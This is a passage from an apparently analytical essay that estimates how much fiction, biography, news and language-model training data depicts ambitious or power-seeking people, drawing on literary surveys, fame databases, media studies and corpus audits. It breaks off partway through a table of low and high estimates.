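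On the villain-to-hero scale, GPT-4o gave 54.6% of the main characters a 4 or a 5 and 26.0% a neutral 3. The remaining characters, about one in five, are presented as bad. Five trained students rated 50 of the stories as a check. GPT-4o's ratings on this scale correlated 0.83 with the students' average, higher than the students' agreement with one another (0.70). The model was less reliable on the sixteen questions, where it tended to find more moral content than people did.

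The team rated how favourably a character was portrayed separately from how the character behaved, because a story can celebrate someone who harms people. The results suggest that folktales sometimes do this. A favourable portrayal was more closely linked to good deeds (a correlation of 0.68) than to the absence of bad ones (0.45). Characters who lied or acted selfishly also tended to betray their group (0.59). Defying authority was only weakly correlated with the other vices (0.16 to 0.24), and a youngest son who outwits a king is often the hero of the tale.

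None of the sixteen questions is about ambition, and the closest trait they cover is selfishness. The study shows that most main characters in folktales are portrayed with approval, but it doesn't show that they have moderate ambitions, since a hero can be brave and loyal and still be determined to get half the kingdom. The regional figures also call for caution, because the collection has 603 Germanic tales but only 76 from Africa and 32 from South America.

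Adults select stories for schoolchildren more deliberately, because they want to set an example. For *The Achieving Society* (1961), the psychologist David McClelland had coders score stories from children's school readers for the achievement motive, which he defined as a concern with doing well by some standard of excellence. He scored the desire for power separately. The stories came from 23 countries in the 1920s and about 40 countries around 1950. Countries differed widely, and those whose stories scored higher for achievement tended to have faster economic growth afterwards, though later researchers had trouble reproducing that link. The coding still shows that a whole genre can present persistent effort as a model without also recommending power, and that the amount of such text depends on where and when people wrote it.

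Film scripts may provide more direct evidence of forceful characters. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) analysed 772 scripts with about 21,000 characters. Online workers first judged how much agency 2,000 transitive verbs (verbs that take an object) imply, meaning how decisive the subject seems and how able to push the story forward. For 1,700 verbs, they judged whether the subject or the object has more power. For example, someone who waits for a prince has little agency, and someone who implores a tribunal has less power than the tribunal.

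The workers found high agency in 78.1% of the verbs, and in 72.8% they judged the subject to have more power than the object. Verbs in the scripts had a similar distribution, which varied little between films. These percentages come from the list of verbs, and most transitive verbs describe somebody doing something to somebody or something else, so they don't show that film characters are domineering. "Rescue", for example, puts the subject in a stronger position than the object, but it is weak evidence that the subject wants power. The labels are also rough, as two workers gave the same verb the same label only a little over half the time.

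The method works better for comparing groups of characters. Sap and colleagues found that male characters had more agency and power than female ones, even after adjusting for how much the scripts contain about each. An increase of one standard deviation in a character's share of high-agency verbs was associated with about 60% lower odds that the character was a woman. If films contain a surplus of forceful people, it is therefore concentrated among men, who were also about two thirds of the characters. Main characters also differ from one another. In the plot summary of *Frozen*, Elsa has high power and agency, while Anna, also a protagonist, has much less of both.

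Sap and colleagues also mention that plot summaries lean more towards active verbs than scripts do, which fits people's tendency to leave out the aimless parts when they retell events. This matters because summaries make up much of what people write about films and novels.

Another way to study framing is to ask what lesson a story teaches. In *Story Morals* (2024), Hobson and colleagues used a series of prompts to get GPT-4 to write morals for stories in several genres, then checked the morals against human judgement. *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* applies this approach to more than 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries of twentieth- and twenty-first-century novels. Because the wording of a moral depends on the prompt, the study assigned prompts at random and then grouped the keywords that occurred together.

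Extracting morals on this scale could eventually show what proportion of novels warn against ambition, which no survey of readers is large enough to do. But if models identify more moral content than people do, as Mitran and colleagues found with folktales, they will label some stories as warnings when few readers would notice one. Readers also differ in the lessons they draw from the same story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares morals written by people and by models in several languages, starts from evidence that these lessons can depend on the reader's culture and values. Some readers may think a tale about a merchant who risks everything and loses it is about greed, while readers elsewhere may think it is about bad luck.

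### Stories that admire the ambitious

Some characters in the British survey do not fit its main pattern. Carroll and colleagues name Becky Sharp, who climbs through society by charm and deceit in *Vanity Fair*, and Heathcliff and Catherine of *Wuthering Heights*. Johnson and colleagues also name Dorian Gray. Such characters are disagreeable or dangerous but also adventurous and open-minded, and readers dislike them but also pity or grudgingly admire them. When readers disagreed about whether a character was a protagonist or an antagonist, the team followed the majority, so much of this ambivalence is lost in the averages.

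Carroll and colleagues reply that a few exceptions do not upset the larger pattern, and they are right about the averages. But the exceptions include the extremely ambitious people that the objection about skewed text is about. Heathcliff spends years getting hold of two family estates in order to take revenge, and ruins several lives, including his own. He is an extreme goal-driven agent, while most of the survey's antagonists are snobs and fortune-hunters. The survey measured characters' motives but not how far they would go to satisfy them. Novelists may condemn ordinary greed quite consistently, but people who stake everything on one aim much less consistently.

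Modern antihero fiction builds on this uncertainty. The television series *Breaking Bad*, for instance, follows a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord, and lets viewers share his satisfaction at each success before they see the damage. That damage serves as a warning, but it comes late in the story, so a model that learns from a single scene, or from a fan's account of the best moments, may miss it.

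A character can also be obsessed without wanting wealth or rank. Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick* gives up the profits of a whaling voyage to hunt the whale that maimed him, and nearly everyone on his ship drowns because of it. A score for social dominance would not capture most of what is wrong with him, although he does command his crew. The ending is a clear warning, yet readers have long found him magnificent, and he speaks much of the book's best language.

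Heroic epic is the strongest counterexample to the view that literature treats dominance as a fault. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon and Achilles quarrel over a captive woman because losing her would mean losing honour, and the poem presents honour as being as important as they think it is. Achilles knows that he can live a long life at home or die young and be famous, and he ends up with the second, which no satisficer would choose.

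Even so, the *Iliad* does more than praise conquest. *Personality Concepts in Early 20th Century American Literature* reports that Passakos and De Raad (2009) counted 1,057 descriptions of character traits in the poem, most of them concerning agreeableness and conscientiousness. The count includes both ends of each scale, so a word for quarrelsome would count toward agreeableness as much as a word for kind, but it still shows how much attention the poet pays to how warriors treat one another. The opening lines also blame Achilles' anger for countless deaths on his own side. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost says that he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead. Epic admires extreme ambition more openly than the Victorian novel does, but it also shows the harm that ambition does.

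Characters in Jane Austen's quiet domestic novels also struggle for power, though through marriages, inheritances and invitations rather than conquest. They made up 56 of the survey's 435 characters and received 29% of the questionnaires, so Carroll and colleagues could analyse her novels separately. Her antagonists are more concerned with social dominance than those of the period in general, with scores of 1.29 for the women and 0.92 for the men.

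Austen's heroines score −0.42 on the same factor, and the men they marry score −0.36. Because the heroines are further below average than most protagonists, two or three times as much text about a heroine as about an antagonist is enough to offset the antagonist's score, and Elizabeth Bennet has far more than that. By this rough measure, someone who reads a whole Austen novel spends most of the time with people who care less about dominance than the average character.

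Carroll and colleagues note that virtually everyone in these novels, good or bad, wants rank and money. The antagonists put them above everything else, whereas the protagonists weigh them against character, affection and intelligence. Elizabeth refuses Mr Collins, who will inherit her family's house, and at first refuses Mr Darcy, who has a much larger one. She wants a comfortable life, but will not sacrifice everything else for the richest one available. This is close to the difference between a satisficer and a maximizer, and Pride and Prejudice may be the survey's best example of a novel that presents moderation as admirable. However, its moderate characters have private incomes. Austen's heroines score −0.71 on subsistence, the lowest of any group of her main characters, because Austen leaves out almost everyone who has to work.

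## Counts of real people in biography, history and news

Wikipedia covers many people who worked for a living, but very few of them had ordinary jobs. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) combines biographies from seven European-language editions of Wikipedia with Wikidata, its companion database of facts. It includes 2.29 million people, about one in 43,000 of everyone who has ever lived, and sorts them by the field in which each had the most influence.

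| Field | Share of people | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 30.6% | Mostly actors, writers, painters and musicians |
| Sports and games | 27.7% | Football, baseball and basketball players, among others |
| Leadership | 27.0% | Politicians (14.2%), military (3.2%), lawyers (3.2%), religious figures (3.1%), business leaders (2.0%), nobles (1.7%) |
| Science and discovery | 11.9% | Mostly academics, with a few explorers and inventors |
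| Other | 2.1% | Workers, relatives of famous people, criminals |

The selection is severe, but few of the people selected were conquerors. The military group includes ordinary soldiers as well as commanders, and the politicians include activists and trade unionists. Farmers, who made up most of humanity for most of recorded history, are counted in the remaining 2.1%, along with librarians, printers, rulers' children and serial killers.

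A group can receive a small share of text and still be greatly overrepresented. If one person in a million is a conqueror or a dictator, and these people receive 1% of all the text about people, their selection weight is about 10,000.

Drive alone is rarely enough to get someone into the database. If one person in a thousand has been an extreme goal-driven agent, there have been about 98 million of them. The database contains only 2.29 million people of any kind, so at least 97 in every 100 of these agents must be missing from it. Most of the missing presumably failed, or succeeded at something that nobody recorded.

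However, success in the largest fields usually takes long and intense effort. An Olympic swimmer who gives up school and friends to train may well count as an extreme goal-driven agent, without any wish to rule over anybody. In *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2016) tested how closely fame follows achievement in sports with good records. Among 19 Olympic swimmers, gold medals and gender explained 74% of the variation in the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the swimmer. Among 52 tennis players, gender and three measures of success explained 34%.

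Wikipedia's surplus of driven people may therefore consist mainly of people who were persistent like Marie Curie, with relatively few like Napoleon. But this inference is based on occupations, which are a poor guide to motives. Some footballers play mostly for the money, and some scientists care more about beating a rival than about the discovery.

### How fame and age change the count

Those shares don't account for length, and Napoleon gets far more text than a reserve goalkeeper. Laouenan and colleagues also built a notability index, which combines the number of language editions that have an article on the person, the total length of those articles, their page views, and the number of basic facts and external links recorded. They list the top ten men and top ten women in each of seven periods, from antiquity to people still alive.

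Only two of the 70 men at the top, Muhammad Ali and Lionel Messi, are known for sport. About 28, or 40%, were political, military or religious leaders, while leaders of all kinds make up 27% of the whole database. Seven, or one in ten, were conquerors or dictators: Alexander the Great, Julius Caesar, Charlemagne, Genghis Khan, Napoleon, Hitler and Fidel Castro. The proportion among the 2.29 million would be far lower.

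The women on the list show that power and ambition are different. Of the ten most notable women who died between 1501 and 1750, nine were queens, most of whom owed their position to birth or marriage. One of the queens, Lady Jane Grey, reigned for nine days at the insistence of her relatives.

The Pantheon database gives a second count. Yu and colleagues included only the 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 language editions, which excludes local figures such as a former mayor of Sacramento. They ranked these people by an index that gives higher scores for steady interest from readers of many languages and for time since birth, which offsets the attention that recent celebrities get. Ten of the 70 people in their top tens for seven periods are conquerors or dictators. Nobody in the top ten for people born between 1500 and 1749, which includes Shakespeare, Newton and Rousseau, ever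 ruled a country, but Hitler, Stalin, Lenin and Mussolini take four of the ten places for people born between 1850 and 1899.

Both sets of lists are rough evidence. Taking ten people from every period gives antiquity as much weight as the present, and Laouenan and colleagues warn against using their index to compare individuals. Their database also records the number of words in each person's biographies. Adding these up by occupation would be an easy and direct way to measure how much of Wikipedia's biographical text is about generals, goalkeepers or people in any other occupation.

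The mix of occupations depends on the era as much as on fame. Religious figures and soldiers dominate the database until the beginning of the fifteenth century. Academics, politicians and artists then become more common, and sportspeople take the lead after 1950. The overall shares don't show these changes because most famous people are recent. *A Brief History of Human Time* describes an earlier database of 1.24 million notable people, more than 60% of whom were still alive in 2015.

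One reason for the change is that later generations forgot most of the others. The database includes about one in 250,000 of the people alive in antiquity, but one in 3,000 of those alive in 1950. Laouenan and colleagues calculate that if every century had the same proportion of people worth remembering, about 15% of them are forgotten every century, and four fifths after a thousand years. The assumption of a constant proportion is doubtful, since a modern country with cinemas and football leagues offers more ways to become famous than ancient Sparta did. But the powerful were also less likely to be forgotten, because a king, unlike a popular singer of the ninth century, left monuments, coins and a successor who needed to prove his descent.

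A language model's training data therefore covers nurses, football defenders and minor novelists born in 1980, but few people born in 880 other than kings, bishops and warriors. Recognising that a text is set in the earlier period does not remove this skew, because the model's data on that period is mostly about such people.

### The same names in the news

Newspapers mention far more people than Wikipedia does, but they mention most of them only once or twice. *Only 15 Minutes?* (van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues, 2013) counted every personal name in the available pages of the *New York Times* for five years between 1988 and 2008. In each of those years, about 60% of the coverage went to 1% of the names. The average name in that 1% therefore received about 150 times as much coverage as the average name in the other 99%. This comparison excludes people the newspaper never mentioned.

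Van de Rijt and colleagues studied about 2,200 English-language newspapers and news sites, mainly to find out whether fame lasts. They found rapid turnover only among the least famous names, although many sociologists had described it as typical of celebrities in general. Of all the coverage in 2008 of people with at least 100 mentions that year, 96% went to names that had already been in the news three years earlier. Even actors and singers stayed in the news. Text about famous people therefore keeps accumulating around the same individuals, which makes the imbalance in an archive of many years worse than it would be if new people regularly replaced them.

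These numbers measure fame, and famous people vary in character. The three people mentioned most in one of the random samples were an American football quarterback, the first minister of Scotland and the chief justice of the United States. All three had reached the top of a competitive profession, which suggests some ambition, but a count of names doesn't measure how much or what kind.

In *Deciding What's News*, the sociologist Gans (1979) analysed domestic stories, excluding the Vietnam War, in *Newsweek* from 1967, 1971 and 1975 and on the CBS evening news from 1967. Well-known people took up 71% to 85% of the coverage. Fewer than fifty individuals, most of them high federal officials, appeared repeatedly. The president was the only person whose routine activities counted as news, and in 1975 he received 23% of the magazine's space for well-known people.

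Ordinary people received about a fifth of the coverage in most years and a tenth in 1975, and the ones journalists chose were not typical. Protesters, rioters and strikers made up between 32% and 43% of the ordinary people in the news, and victims between 20% and 33%. Most of the others had broken the law, taken up an unusual hobby or answered an opinion poll. Gans points out that the news hardly ever covered how people work or what they do in their families, churches and clubs. In 1974, every news outlet gave far more room to Nelson Rockefeller's appointment as vice-president than to Congress changing a pension law that affected millions of workers.

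This evidence is old and covers only national news in one country, and local papers have always printed more stories about school fairs and retirements. But it shows that even when journalists write about ordinary people, they choose moments of conflict or disaster, which counts of names do not reveal. A model that discounted every famous person in its training data would therefore still have a distorted picture of everyone else.

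### Extreme views and difficult personalities

Studies of the United States Congress show more clearly what journalists prefer, because everyone in the comparison holds the same office. A 2017 study by Wagner and Gruszczynski, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, examined 242,030 *New York Times* articles about members of Congress over twenty years. It placed each member's politics on a standard scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The newspaper gave the most extreme members of the House of Representatives more than three times as much coverage as moderates, and the most extreme senators more than twice as much. The evening news on NBC and CBS also favoured extreme House members, but mentioned extreme and moderate senators about equally often. The television data covered only one Congress and 1,680 segments.

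In Nieman Lab's *46,218 news transcripts show ideologically extreme politicians get more airtime* (2021), Darr, Padgett and Dunaway report a similar pattern in a larger set of television broadcasts. They searched transcripts from three cable and three broadcast networks from 2005 to 2013 for House members speaking on air. When they divided the members into five equal groups from left to right, the two outermost groups spoke most often. The effect was strongest on the far right, and cable networks favoured the extremes more than broadcast networks did.

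However, politicians with extreme views are not always the most ambitious. A senator who badly wants to be president may move towards the centre to win votes, while a member with fringe opinions may have no prospect of higher office and no interest in it. Ambition can still encourage extreme statements. Darr and colleagues explain that new members used to advance through committees, where party leaders punished anyone who went against the party. National attention now matters more, so members benefit from standing out, and some newcomers hire staff for publicity instead of legislation. For them, an extreme statement may be a way to advance. But the transcripts do not show which members spoke for this reason and which meant what they said.

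*The Effect of Politicians' Personality on Their Media Visibility* (2020) covered 339 sitting politicians in three countries and found that less agreeable and more extraverted politicians appeared in the news more often. Disagreeableness was also the trait most typical of the power-seeking villains in the survey of British novels, so journalists and novelists seem to favour some of the same kinds of people. But open-minded and emotionally stable politicians also got more coverage, and those traits do not suggest a tyrannical personality.

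*Unique Personalities in the Limelight?* (2026) tested the darker traits directly in 159 candidates from 85 national elections in 52 countries. Emotionally stable candidates were again more visible overall. Narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) brought extra coverage in countries whose media concentrate on personalities and bad news. A corpus that draws heavily on text from those countries will therefore probably contain more manipulative politicians.

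In both studies, it is hard to tell whether journalists are attracted to such people or simply report what they do. Disagreeable politicians start more quarrels, so an editor who cared only about quarrels would still name them more often. The reason doesn't change how many mentions a language model is trained on, but it does affect what the articles are about.

The evidence on chief executives is weaker and points the other way. In *Intermediary Perception of Narcissistic and Humble CEO Traits*, Brunzel (2024) counted articles about 63 chief executives of large American companies in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times* from 2013 to 2015. Other researchers had already measured the executives' narcissism and humility by showing videos of them to raters. A few executives received most of the coverage, but the correlation between narcissism and the number of articles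 was only 0.03. The correlation for humility was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. A company's size and results predicted coverage much better than its chief executive's personality.

The study covered 63 people, so its result for narcissism is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.3. This rules out a strong preference for narcissists but not a modest one. Some of the study's statistical models also include so many variables (up to 29) that they could hardly have detected a small effect.

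Executives can also influence their own coverage. *Pay me with fame, not mammon*, by Aabo, Jacobsen and Stendys, found that narcissistic executives accept lower pay in return for media coverage, and that companies already in the public eye take advantage of this. Narcissistic executives could therefore be concentrated at heavily covered companies even if no journalist preferred them. According to an article published by LSE, journalists seek out executives who look different from the usual ones or whose companies break with the rest of their industry, and some executives promote themselves through press releases and social media. Self-promotion is closer to the social dominance motive than an unusual strategy is, but a founder who has no desire for power can also become a celebrity by doing something new.

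### What ordinary days and goals look like

Measuring how far biography, history and news depart from normal life requires a description of normal life that wasn't selected for being interesting. The best source is the time-use survey, in which people record what they did through the day. *Latitudinal trends in human primary activities* compiles surveys from several countries and gives averages for employees on weekdays.

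| Country | Work | Sleep | Eating | Watching television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 h 55 min | 7 h 45 min | 1 h 00 min | 2 h 40 min |
| United Kingdom | 7 h 25 min | 7 h 45 min | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 55 min |
| France | 6 h 55 min | 7 h 35 min | 1 h 55 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Spain | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 30 min | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 30 min |

The American employees spent about a sixth of their waking time watching television. A biography that kept to that proportion would spend one chapter in six on it and would be hard to publish. People who don't work every day have even more varied days. *The TimeUse+ data set* used a phone app to record four weeks in the lives of people in Switzerland. Participants averaged 3 hours 45 minutes of work a day, nearly 7 hours of sleep, almost 2 hours of leisure and half an hour of shopping.

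These surveys cover rich countries, and a subsistence farmer's day looks different. They also record people's activities but not their aims. Marie Curie's diary would have shown long hours of work broken up by meals and sleep, and so would the diary of a clerk who hated every minute. Still, most of the days surveyed are divided among several purposes, none of which takes up all the time left after sleep, as one would expect of people who satisfice.

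Surveys of values give better evidence of people's aims. In 2001 the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in dozens of countries rank ten kinds of value as guiding principles in their lives. Benevolence, or care for the people one knows, usually ranked at or near the top. Power, which Schwartz defines as social status and control over people and resources, ranked among the lowest, and achievement fell in between. Power in this sense is nearly the same as the social dominance motive.

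People may understate their wish for power when a psychologist asks about it, but the ranking is so similar across countries that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Even understated answers are evidence about norms, because people know which answers others approve of. In *Newsweek*, up to 85% of the space went to well-known people, most of them in official positions. Together with the ranking, this suggests that news readers spend much of their reading time on people whose work revolves around power, which most people say matters little to them.

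### Admiration, criticism and scandal

The novelists in the British survey mostly disapproved of characters who sought power. Biographers are more divided, and have been since antiquity. Plutarch, who wrote paired lives of Greek and Roman leaders in the early second century, admired many of his subjects and presented their virtues as examples. But he introduced the lives of Demetrius and Mark Antony as warnings, because he thought readers learn from bad conduct too. Readers have long taken conquerors as models. In his life of Caesar, Plutarch reports that Caesar wept after reading about Alexander, who at the same age had already been king of so many peoples.

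Modern business and military biographies often admire their subjects. They explain how a founder built a company or how a general won a campaign, and treat harshness towards colleagues as necessary for the achievement. Critical historians put more emphasis on the harm. Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), for instance, takes more than a thousand pages to describe how Robert Moses gained control of public building in New York and how this harmed the people whose homes stood in the way. A hostile biography adds as much text about a power-seeker as a friendly one of the same length, so criticism changes how such people are portrayed without reducing their overrepresentation.

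Crimes, scandals and investigations took up between 17% and 34% of domestic coverage in Gans's news samples, with the highest figure in 1975, in the aftermath of Watergate. Between 7% and 22% of the coverage of well-known people was about those who had broken, or were accused of breaking, the law or accepted standards of conduct. Heads of large corporations appeared rarely, and mostly when they were in legal trouble or in conflict with the government. Harcup and O'Neill found that bad news is the most common kind. Together, these findings suggest that much of the reporting on powerful people is cautionary.

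Gans's count is incomplete even for the magazines he studied, because he left out their business sections, where readers were more likely to find admiring profiles of executives. Brunzel's figures for later business reporting show that articles about 63 chief executives contained two to three times as many positive emotion words as negative ones in each of three newspapers. But positive words outnumber negative ones in most English prose, so this is weak evidence of admiration. The comparisons between narcissistic and humble executives are too inconsistent to show which kind journalists treat more favorably.

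Wikipedia's editors seldom include people just for doing harm. Laouenan and colleagues put people known only for notorious acts, such as serial killers, in the 2.1% of the database labelled "other". Dictators appear under politics, alongside democratic prime ministers, and their articles describe massacres in the same neutral tone as railway building. This leaves judgement to the reader, so the articles contain the facts that would condemn a conqueror but little of the shock that would mark his conduct as abnormal.

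Scandal can also prolong fame. Van de Rijt and colleagues cite an argument by the sociologist Charles Kurzman and others that publicity about celebrities' misdeeds helps keep them famous. The earlier coverage also remains available after a scandal. In 2014 business magazines celebrated Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, for her single-minded devotion to one idea. A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's technology did not work as claimed, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of fraud. The archives still hold the admiring profiles, which give no hint of the fraud, along with the reports of the trial.

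## Audits of the text that models are trained on

Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, and developers filter it, reweight it and increasingly rewrite it before training, so counts of people in Wikipedia or the *New York Times* do not show how much of a model's training text is about such people. Several audits of open corpora describe the resulting text, but they classify it by form and subject, not by the character of the people in it.

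### Narrative in the Dolma corpus

The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens, so that outsiders could study training text. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measured how story-like Dolma's passages are, using eleven ratings and a count of events per token.

Five of the ratings concern agency: whether the reader follows events from a character's viewpoint; the character's emotions; the character's thoughts and goals; changes in the character's health, mind, relationships or circumstances; and conflict. Each runs from 1 (absent) to 5 (what the passage is mainly about). A passage scores 1 on conflict if nothing in it opposes anyone, and 5 if an opposition dominates it throughout. Four ratings cover setting, including how firmly a passage is anchored in a time and a place, and the last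 two cover whether events follow and cause one another.

One researcher rated 400 passages by hand, and two other people rated some of them as a check. The team then had the language model Gemma 4 rate 25,000 passages, and trained much smaller classifiers to copy its ratings. On passages set aside for testing, the classifiers' agreement with the human ratings was 0.72 for conflict and 0.62 for change of state, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.77 and 0.69.

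For the main sample, the team drew about 51 million three-sentence passages, scored each for how likely it was to be narrative, and kept 13.3 million from 3.7 million documents. Of these passages, 67% came from web pages, 21% from news, 6% from Wikipedia and a related collection, 4% from Reddit, and 2% from the old books of Project Gutenberg. The average document contributed three or four passages, so a long novel counts about as much as a forum thread.

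The team deliberately enriched the sample with narrative by drawing three quarters of the passages from those that the first classifier judged more likely than not to be narrative, and a quarter from the unfiltered pool. If one passage in five in Dolma were narrative, the sample would be 80% narrative (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2). The team also left out source code, mathematics and scientific papers. Johnson, Ash and colleagues therefore warn that a raw share from this sample is not a share of Dolma. Comparisons between sources are safer.

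Even in the enriched sample, agency scores cluster near 1, and about 40% of the documents had no passage with two events. Much of the text that a classifier labels as narrative contains little about what anybody wants.

Reddit posts and Gutenberg books score high on viewpoint and conflict, and lower on anchoring in time. Wikipedia has the opposite profile, with many dates but little conflict or inner life, which fits the neutral tone of its articles on dictators. The paper identifies no such profile for news or general web pages. However, text about crime and law, which is common in news, scores high on conflict and quite low on viewpoint, so readers learn who attacked whom but not how either person experienced it.

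Conflict is a poor proxy for ambition. One of the paper's sample passages is a court report from Norwich about a woman who punched another woman after demanding to know who had her handbag. The scale also counts struggles with oneself, an institution or a machine, so Reddit's high score may come more from everyday disputes, such as quarrels with landlords, than from attempts to gain power.

Documents also vary widely around these averages. Those from the same source vary almost as much as the whole sample does, and Reddit posts vary even more. A developer who added Reddit posts to a corpus to include more stories would get both accounts of abusive childhoods and requests for design ideas.

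### Formats of web pages, and what filters do to them

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the team had removed duplicates and garbled text. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the team trained a small classifier on those labels to label the rest. Where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it on more than 90% of pages.

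The table gives each format's percentage of the text, first in the cleaned corpus and then after three ways of choosing from it.

| Format | Cleaned web text | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM-fasttext filter | Mix tuned to two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
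| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Question forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics) is a very small part of the web. Personal blogs take up twelve times as much. Creative writing, news, nonfiction and knowledge articles (such as encyclopedia entries) together make up 21% of the cleaned text. Selected writing had a similar share, one fifth, in the earlier worked example, but that example counted only text about people, and many knowledge articles are about other subjects, such as minerals or software.

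Developers usually train on only part of such a corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that a small classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, scores highly for educational value. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Developers can also set the proportions deliberately. For the last column, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two standard tests, one of academic and professional knowledge and one of common sense.

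Depending on these choices, creative writing makes up between 0.3% and 5.4% of the text. None of these choices was meant to change how many heroes or villains the text contains. Fiction apparently does little to raise scores on these tests, so the tuned mix has very little of it.

Filters also change which real people appear. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of creative writing by about a third but doubles that of nonfiction writing, the category for profiles, memoirs and obituaries. History, a topic that includes geography and archaeology, rises from about 2% of the text to 9%. A developer who chose this filter partly to remove fictional tyrants could therefore increase the share of text about real ones.

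The particular pages a filter keeps within a format also matter. Wettig and colleagues copied only a filter's proportions of topics and formats, and picked the pages within each category at random. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit on a set of tests, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Much of DCLM-fasttext's effect seems to come from which pages it keeps within a category. Nobody has checked whether the stories it keeps have more ruthless characters than the ones it drops.

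Cutting the amount of fiction would reduce marginal skew but might leave conditional skew unchanged. If a developer removes half the novels at random, roughly the same proportion of those left will be about conquerors, and a model that recognises a text as a novel will still tend to predict a conqueror in it.

### Recent training mixes

Web pages no longer dominate every training mix. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose makers released the training data as well as the finished models. Four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The final mix grew out of a candidate with these proportions:

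| Kind of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web text, including rewritten pages | 36.8% |
| Source code | 13.4% |
| Worked solutions to programming tasks | 11.6% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7% |
| Instructions and sample conversations | 4.1% |
| Synthetic texts that demonstrate a "behavior" | 16.4% |
| Other languages | 5.0% |

For the four models, the team then moved about four percentage points of the mix from web text to mathematics and other languages. About two fifths of the mix is code, mathematics and instructions, which portray few characters of any kind.

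About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning that language models wrote them. A year earlier, the same group's *K2-V2* (2025) instead reported prioritising natural text in pretraining to keep the model grounded in "real-world distributions". The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web text.

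To make the "behavior" texts, the *K2-Horizon* team gave an open model from OpenAI a question, some relevant web documents and a kind of thinking to demonstrate. Almost 900 billion tokens of these texts demonstrate planning, with timelines, fixed budgets and lists of risks. Biographies of conquerors seldom show this kind of goal pursuit, and the texts may lead a model to associate planning more with restraint. But a model that writes training text also adds its own patterns. When the same model wrote programming tasks, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" The team had to remove this phrase, but it would be much harder to notice if the model described every company founder as relentless.

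Books make up an uncertain but probably small share of these mixes. *K2-Horizon* names only one source of English books, a set of Project Gutenberg books from before 1919 called PG-19, and does not give its share of the mix. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the first-stage mix for the open model Olmo 3 is 76.9% web text, 12.6% academic PDFs, 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics, with no separate entry for books. Smaller research projects sometimes use a larger share of books. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a mix of 60 billion tokens with 8.1% books, 11.9% Reddit, 8.8% news and 6.0% Wikipedia.

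Open projects rely on books that are out of copyright, so much of their fiction is from the nineteenth century or earlier. This makes the survey of British novels more relevant to models trained on this text than its narrow sample suggests.

The makers of commercial models disclose far less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally name broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text, without giving proportions. Even companies that let anyone download their models rarely release the data, as *K2-Horizon* points out. Lawsuits have revealed a little more, as when a judge in a 2025 copyright case described how Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books. Five million books of 100,000 words each would be about 650 billion tokens, or 3% of a corpus of 22 trillion. Commercial models may therefore learn from far more modern novels and business biographies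 than open models do, but outsiders cannot check whether this is so.

### A low and a high estimate

These audits allow a rough estimate of how much training text depicts extremely goal-driven people. The estimate includes only text that is mainly about such a person, whether a scientist like Marie Curie or a conqueror like Napoleon.

The low case uses the *K2-Horizon* mix and makes these assumptions:

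- Web text and other languages make up 40% of the mix, and their formats have the same shares as in the cleaned web text above.
- Code, mathematics, instructions and synthetic "behavior" texts depict no extreme people, and the share of old books is too small to matter.
- Extreme people take up 5% of creative writing and 1% of news, nonfiction and knowledge articles.
- Half of all other web text is about people, and one in a thousand of those people is extreme, which gives 0.05%.

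The high case uses the book-rich research mix:

- All of its books are as selective as fiction, and its web pages have the formats that DCLM-fasttext leaves.
- Extreme people take up 30% of books and creative writing, and 10% of news, nonfiction and reference text.
- They take up 1% of Reddit and other web pages, and none of the instructions, mathematics and scientific papers.

| Kind of text | Low case: share of corpus | Low case: part about extreme people | High case: share of corpus | High case: part about extreme people |
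|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and creative writing | 0.8% | 5% | 10.3% | 30% |
| News, nonfiction and reference | 7.7% | 1% | 31.0% | 10% |
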